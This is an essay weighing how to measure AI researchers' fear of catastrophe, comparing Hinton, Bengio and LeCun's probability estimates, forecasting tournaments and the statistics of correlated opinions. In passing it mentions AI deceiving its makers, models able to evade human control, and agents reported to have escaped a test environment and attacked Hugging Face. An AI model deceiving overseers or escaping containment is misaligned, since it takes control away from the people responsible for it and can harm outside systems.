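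Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long treated AI as a possible threat to humanity, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. A grant shows that the funder considers the work important, but the researcher who accepts it might be just as happy studying something else.

Under broader definitions of safety research, the number of articles has almost no link to fear. ETO's *AI safety* lists the ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is on the list with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Bosch needs AI that works reliably in a car, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of their research on their own websites.

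### Donations and retirement savings

Donations can show concern that time spent on alignment misses, because a researcher who would be bad at alignment can still pay someone else to do it. A survey should ask what people gave last year, not what they plan to give. Yudkowsky recalls that in the early years of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later.

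Retirement savings get more attention in the press. *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* (Tangermann) relays a report in The Atlantic that Nate Soares and others have stopped saving, and includes the quote "I just don't expect the world to be around." Steven Adler's post in Fortune (2025) is weaker evidence because it says that he wondered how much to save for retirement, not that he had stopped.

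Some people stop saving because they expect AI to make everyone rich. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that Elon Musk called saving for retirement "irrelevant" because people would be able to have whatever they wanted. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes people who consider American workplace pension accounts pointless because they expect AI to transform society. *Rational retirement plans* gives two reasons not to save: savings will be useless if superintelligence goes badly, and nearly worthless if it goes well.

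Suppose one person thinks there is a 40% chance of doom before they retire and a 5% chance of an abundance that makes savings pointless, which leaves a 55% chance that they will need the money. Another person puts doom at 2% and abundance at 50%, which leaves 48%. The second person has slightly more reason to stop saving, although they are far less worried.

Continuing to save for retirement is even weaker evidence of how concerned a researcher is. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance still sees a 90% chance of avoiding it, and without savings they could be poor in old age. Tax rules can also favour retirement accounts for people who plan to withdraw the money early, so someone who expects the world to end soon may still have a reason to use one.

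A survey that measured concern only by retirement saving could count very worried people as calm. One contributor to the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* is still saving for retirement, but within a few months had come to expect AGI about twenty years sooner than before. They compared this to receiving a terminal diagnosis, and sought counselling and took antidepressants. They also changed career, and now donate only to reducing existential risk.

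### How much climate researchers fly

We can test whether private conduct reveals belief by looking at people whose beliefs are not in much doubt. Climate researchers know better than almost anyone that flying warms the planet. In 2020, Lorraine Whitmarsh, Stuart Capstick and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,400 researchers, which found that climate specialists flew slightly more than others, about five times a year compared with four. In a 2019 study, Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of British Columbia examined records of academics' work trips and found that sustainability researchers' flights caused about as much pollution as those of a comparison group.

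How often climate researchers fly is probably a poor measure of how much they care about the climate. Their work involves conferences and fieldwork, and staying at home would hurt their careers while making almost no difference to the temperature. AI researchers who keep their jobs face a similar choice, although the comparison isn't exact. Flying is a side effect of climate research, whereas building more capable AI is what worried AI researchers think is dangerous.

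Whitmarsh and colleagues also found that climate researchers were more likely than others to have taken steps to reduce or offset their flying. These steps showed their concern, even though the researchers still flew more. The equivalent question for AI researchers would be whether they have ever turned down a project, job or grant because of AI risk.

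## Combining the measures, with three Turing Award winners as the example

A single interview, signature or job change can mislead, so it helps to look at several measures for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, are good examples because all three have talked about AI's dangers for years and have changed their jobs or their research since 2023.

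### Hinton's changing numbers

In 2024 Hinton said he thought the existential risk from AI was more than 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about superintelligence, ends the quotation there, and so does *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*. But Hinton added that he doesn't usually give that number, because other people think the risk is lower. He would put it at about 10–20% after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

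Hinton's own impression is over 50%, but his estimate falls to 10–20% after he allows for the possibility that his colleagues are right and he is wrong. If his own impression were 50% and his colleagues averaged 5%, he would reach 15% by giving his own view a weight of about 22% and theirs 78%. A survey that asked him for "the probability" could get either estimate, depending on how he read the question.

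His figures also differ in what they predict and by when.

| When | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| 2024 | over 50%, or 10–20% allowing for other people's views | "existential threat" | none |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control | none |
| September 2026 | 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |

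Hinton still worked at Google when he made the "not inconceivable" remark, and according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he added, "That's all I'll say."

The Guardian's report of the December 2024 figure was headlined *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024). A blog that reposted the story, *AI vs hoomans🍌* (2024), includes the radio exchange behind it. Asked if he had changed his mind about his earlier estimate of 10%, Hinton answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister who was guest-editing the programme, told Hinton his estimate was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything." The headline presents this rather offhand answer as a clear change of mind.

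The September 2026 figure of 10% covers ten years, while the earlier range of 10–20% covers 30. Spread evenly, the earlier range would be about 3.5–7% per decade, so the new figure is higher for the next ten years. Hinton may still think the total risk of extinction is the same, but expect it sooner. A Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), quotes him as saying that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

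Hinton was also responding to a number already in the news. Evan Hubinger had just posted his estimate of more than 10%, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Hinton as echoing it. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", which is weaker than offering the number unprompted, but NDTV reported that Hinton says there is a 10% chance.

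Reports of an estimate can also leave out its conditions. Fortune describes the 10–20% as the chance of AI wiping out humans after somebody develops superintelligence, which would make it a conditional probability, not an overall one. *Are we creating alien beings?*, an undated conference summary from Digital Watch, reports that Hinton gave a 20% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within 20 years, a term that could include disasters most people survive.

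Hinton doesn't claim to have calculated these probabilities. International Business Times quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates them is "really just making a wild guess". In October 2026 he told the Guardian that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. In Vienna the same month, he placed himself between deniers who say 0% and prophets of doom who say 99%. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he also thought we would probably be fine if we did the right things. We shouldn't read much into small changes in his numbers.

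### Three records side by side

The table covers the five kinds of concern, with actions split into letters signed and changes of work.

| Measure | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | over 50%, or 10–20% allowing for others' views (2024); 10% within a decade (September 2026) | around 20% for a catastrophe (2023) | below 0.01% (second-hand, undated) |
| Feeling | sleepless for months (May 2023); says he fears AI's future (October 2026) | would be "so much happier" if persuaded not to worry (2023) | "zero concerns" about extinction (October 2026) |
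| Priority | warning the public (since May 2023) | preventing catastrophe (since 2023) | preventing centralised control of AI (undated) |
| Policy | slow the race and regulate AI as we do medicines (autumn 2026) | keep models that could evade human control off the market (March 2026) | wide access to open AI models (2023) |
| Letters | extinction statement (2023); Statement on Superintelligence (2025); containment letter (October 2026) | pause letter (2023), plus the three that Hinton signed | Asilomar Principles (2017); Mozilla's statement on openness (2023) |
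| Job or research | left Google (May 2023) | moved into safety research (2023); founded LawZero (2025) | left Meta to start an AI company (2025) |

Most of these entries come from interviews as journalists reported them, so a careful study would go back to the recordings.

Hinton comes closest to saying outright that he is afraid. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said he had been unable to sleep for months. When The Telegraph asked in October 2026 whether he feared the future of AI, he replied, "Yes, because I have children," according to International Business Times' *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

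Regret is a different feeling, and Hinton's record on it is less clear. Landymore writes in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* that Hinton famously said he regretted his life's work. But about when he left Google, Hinton told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets," and said that working on AI had been a wise decision when he made it, even if it had turned out to be unfortunate.

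His departure from Google is also weaker evidence than it appears. He was 75 and told Heaven, in *Erschreckend, wenn man das sieht*, that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering many details. He also wanted to discuss safety without thinking about Google's business, and said in Fortune (2023) that he couldn't do so while Google was paying him. Both reasons could be true, and there is no published figure for what leaving cost him financially.

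Hinton's policy views changed more than his usual 10–20% estimate of the risk, so tracking only that estimate would miss the change. In 2023 he saw no chance of a pause, because China wouldn't stop if the West did. WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he had joined the call to slow AI development. 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian account of a television interview, says he rejects the argument that the West must keep going to avoid falling behind China. The following month he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

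Of the three, Bengio has changed his research the most. In 2023 he said he had been asking people to convince him that he shouldn't worry, and nobody had managed it. That year he also said that even a 0.1% chance of doom would worry him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it. If so, he would have moved into safety research even if his estimate had been 0.1% instead of 20%, so the move doesn't show that his estimate is high.

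Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Its researchers want to build AI that can explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. This fits his main worry, which is about systems that act in the world rather than just answer questions. The Decoder reports that he wants new systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". LawZero's donors presumably share his concern, so he now has some professional interest in the danger being real, but he gained that interest only after he changed direction.

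Landymore relays a criticism from Alex Reisner, who heard Bengio speak at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Bengio talked about AI deceiving its makers and about people misusing it for political advantage, and placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. But he didn't mention how fake videos already affect politics, and said little about chatbots' effects on mental health. This suggests that he gives future harms higher priority, though he may still think the present ones are important.

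LeCun's estimate is the hardest to establish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes it in a list of estimates as below 0.01%, but gives no date or occasion, and the sources cited for the list include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. LeCun dismisses such percentages as gut feelings, so attributing a precise one to him is a little odd. His statement that he has "zero concerns" about extinction is better evidence of what he thinks.

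LeCun does worry about AI. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people see. That helps explain his support for open models, which many companies and countries can use and modify. It also puts him at odds with people who want only a few closely supervised laboratories to handle the most capable systems. If UCL had asked him what one thing worried him most, he could have given a serious answer unrelated to extinction.

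He also signed the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for AI that includes planning for catastrophic and existential risks. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that sceptics such as LeCun could agree to these principles. Someone who counted signatures without reading the texts might therefore have wrongly classified him as worried.

### Which of them are terrified?

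The answer depends on the test.

| Test | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a catastrophe at least 10% | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Gives a catastrophe at least 25% | only by his own impression | no | no | 0 or 1 |
| Says he is afraid | yes | unclear | no | 1 or 2 |
| Changed his work because of the risk | partly | yes | no | 1 or 2 |

Bengio's entry for fear is unclear because wanting someone to relieve a worry isn't quite the same as saying you feel afraid. A longer search of his interviews might settle it. Hinton's entry could also change under a stricter test. Losing sleep for months in 2023 would count as frequent fear at that time, but a one-sentence answer in October 2026 doesn't show how often he feels it now.

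Three people are too few to estimate what share of AI researchers in general would give at least 10%. Even in a random sample of three from the whole field, two doing so would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99%. This sample also isn't random, because a prize committee chose all three for related work on neural networks. They are late in careers that have brought them fame and security, and a 30-year-old engineer with a mortgage and unvested shares may think and speak quite differently.

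### When the measures clash

Averaging different kinds of concern can make very different views look the same. Suppose one researcher gives catastrophe a 20% chance and rates their fear at 8 out of 10, while another gives it an 80% chance and rates their fear at 2. Turning the fear ratings into percentages and averaging them with the probabilities would give both researchers a "concern score" of 50%, even though the first is much more afraid and the second thinks catastrophe is much more likely. It is better to report the two answers separately.

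Sincere worry explains more of Hinton's record than a desire for fame or his age does. He has received plenty of attention, but someone who mainly wanted attention would probably lead with "more than 50%", and Hinton usually gives the lower figure. His age could explain why he left Google in 2023, but not why he has spent the years since then giving interviews about extinction. In iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*, a Greek report of another interview, he says that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to risk all of it on this issue.

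Job changes also give us a rough test of whether researchers say what suits their employer. Hinton spoke more freely after he left Google, so his job had probably been holding him back. If Meta had been the main reason for LeCun's scepticism, we might have expected him to soften after he left. He was as dismissive as ever in October 2026, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, although he still has an AI company to promote.

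Several signals can come from a single cause. Hinton's three signatures don't triple the evidence that he is worried, since someone who signs one such letter is likely to sign the next. His resignation and the interviews he gave that week also overlap as evidence. Estimates from different people can overlap too. If Hinton would have said 5% had Hubinger posted 5%, their two estimates of about 10% count as one piece of evidence.

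The final result should be a range, with the reasons for its width. For Hinton, it would be "10% to over 50%, depending on the time limit and on whether he allows for other people's views". For the three winners, it would be "none to two of them are terrified, depending on the test". A range is harder to quote than a single number, but readers can see what would change the result.

### Does researchers' concern show that AI is dangerous?

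In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate was "not grounded on science". Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) quotes him adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton replied that nobody could calculate the risk from a technology that had never existed, and pointed out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development.

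Huang is right that a Nobel Prize doesn't turn a guess into a measurement. But he has said there is virtually no chance of AI causing extinction by 2030, and he has no better data than Hinton. Hinton's best-known comparison is that nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good argument for caution if the risk from AI is about 10%, but it isn't evidence for that number.

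The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether argument could bring informed people closer together. Superforecasters and specialists in several dangers made private forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them, with rewards for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters on AI risk. The final median forecasts for extinction by AI were the 3% (AI specialists) and 0.38% (superforecasters) mentioned earlier. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

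So at least one group must be badly wrong, and their accuracy on other questions might help show which. In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that the specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. But the best short-term forecasters did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk.

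Grey and Segerie describe an earlier contest in which forecasters also did badly. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. In the following year's contest, forecasters underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it by even more. Neither group has been reliably better at predicting AI, and both have usually expected slower progress than occurred.

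The superforecasters may also have underestimated the danger, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But many may have given low figures because they thought governments would react, or because killing every human being is extremely hard, and AI's high scores on mathematics tests don't refute either reason.

Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement either. If humanity survives, the superforecasters, who said 0.38%, will have assigned that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the specialists, who said 3%, will have assigned it 97%. The ratio between these is only 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters. Extinction would favour the specialists by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

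Knowing how to build AI helps with only part of estimating the chance that it causes human extinction. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century, and a 30% chance of losing control of it if so. Together these give a 24% chance of losing control. The researcher must then estimate how likely everyone is to die if that happens. If they say 5%, the chance of extinction is about 1%, and if they say 90%, it is about 22%. This last estimate depends on biology, military systems and politics, which a machine-learning researcher may understand no better than other educated people.

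Builders don't necessarily spend much time on these questions. Fortune quotes Hinton explaining that researchers follow their curiosity about immediate problems, such as how to make a computer recognise objects in images, rather than starting from questions about the future of humanity. Superforecasters are practised at estimating how often wars, elections and epidemics turn out a given way, but there are no past cases of superhuman AI to count.

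Hinton has been very good at judging what neural networks could learn, but less good at judging when they would learn it and how that would affect society. He worked on neural networks for decades when most people in AI thought the idea was nonsense, as he recalls in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), and he turned out to be right. But in 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need them. Until shortly before he left Google, he thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away.

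Large numbers of worried researchers can also be less informative than they look. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* people give estimates that are equally reliable, and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about nine. Adding thousands more researchers would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

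Errors become correlated when researchers read the same essays, react to the same new model, or defer to the same famous people. Hinton's 10–20% estimate already includes his colleagues' opinions, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts their opinions twice. If those colleagues raised their estimates because Hinton is worried, part of what looks like independent support for his view is his own opinion. The calm researchers' errors can be correlated in the same way, since they read one another too.

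Still, researchers' concern is some evidence about the risk. Suppose widespread concern is twice as likely if the danger is large as if it is small. Someone who initially put the chance of a large danger at 5% should then raise it to about 9.5% after seeing widespread concern. If researchers would be just as worried either way, perhaps because frightening stories spread easily, the same person should stay at 5%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and we can't learn it by counting more worried researchers.

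The reasons researchers give are more useful, because other people can test some of them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, concluded that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. Hinton points to the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, an event he says would once have been science fiction. Engineers can check both claims regardless of how worried Hinton is.
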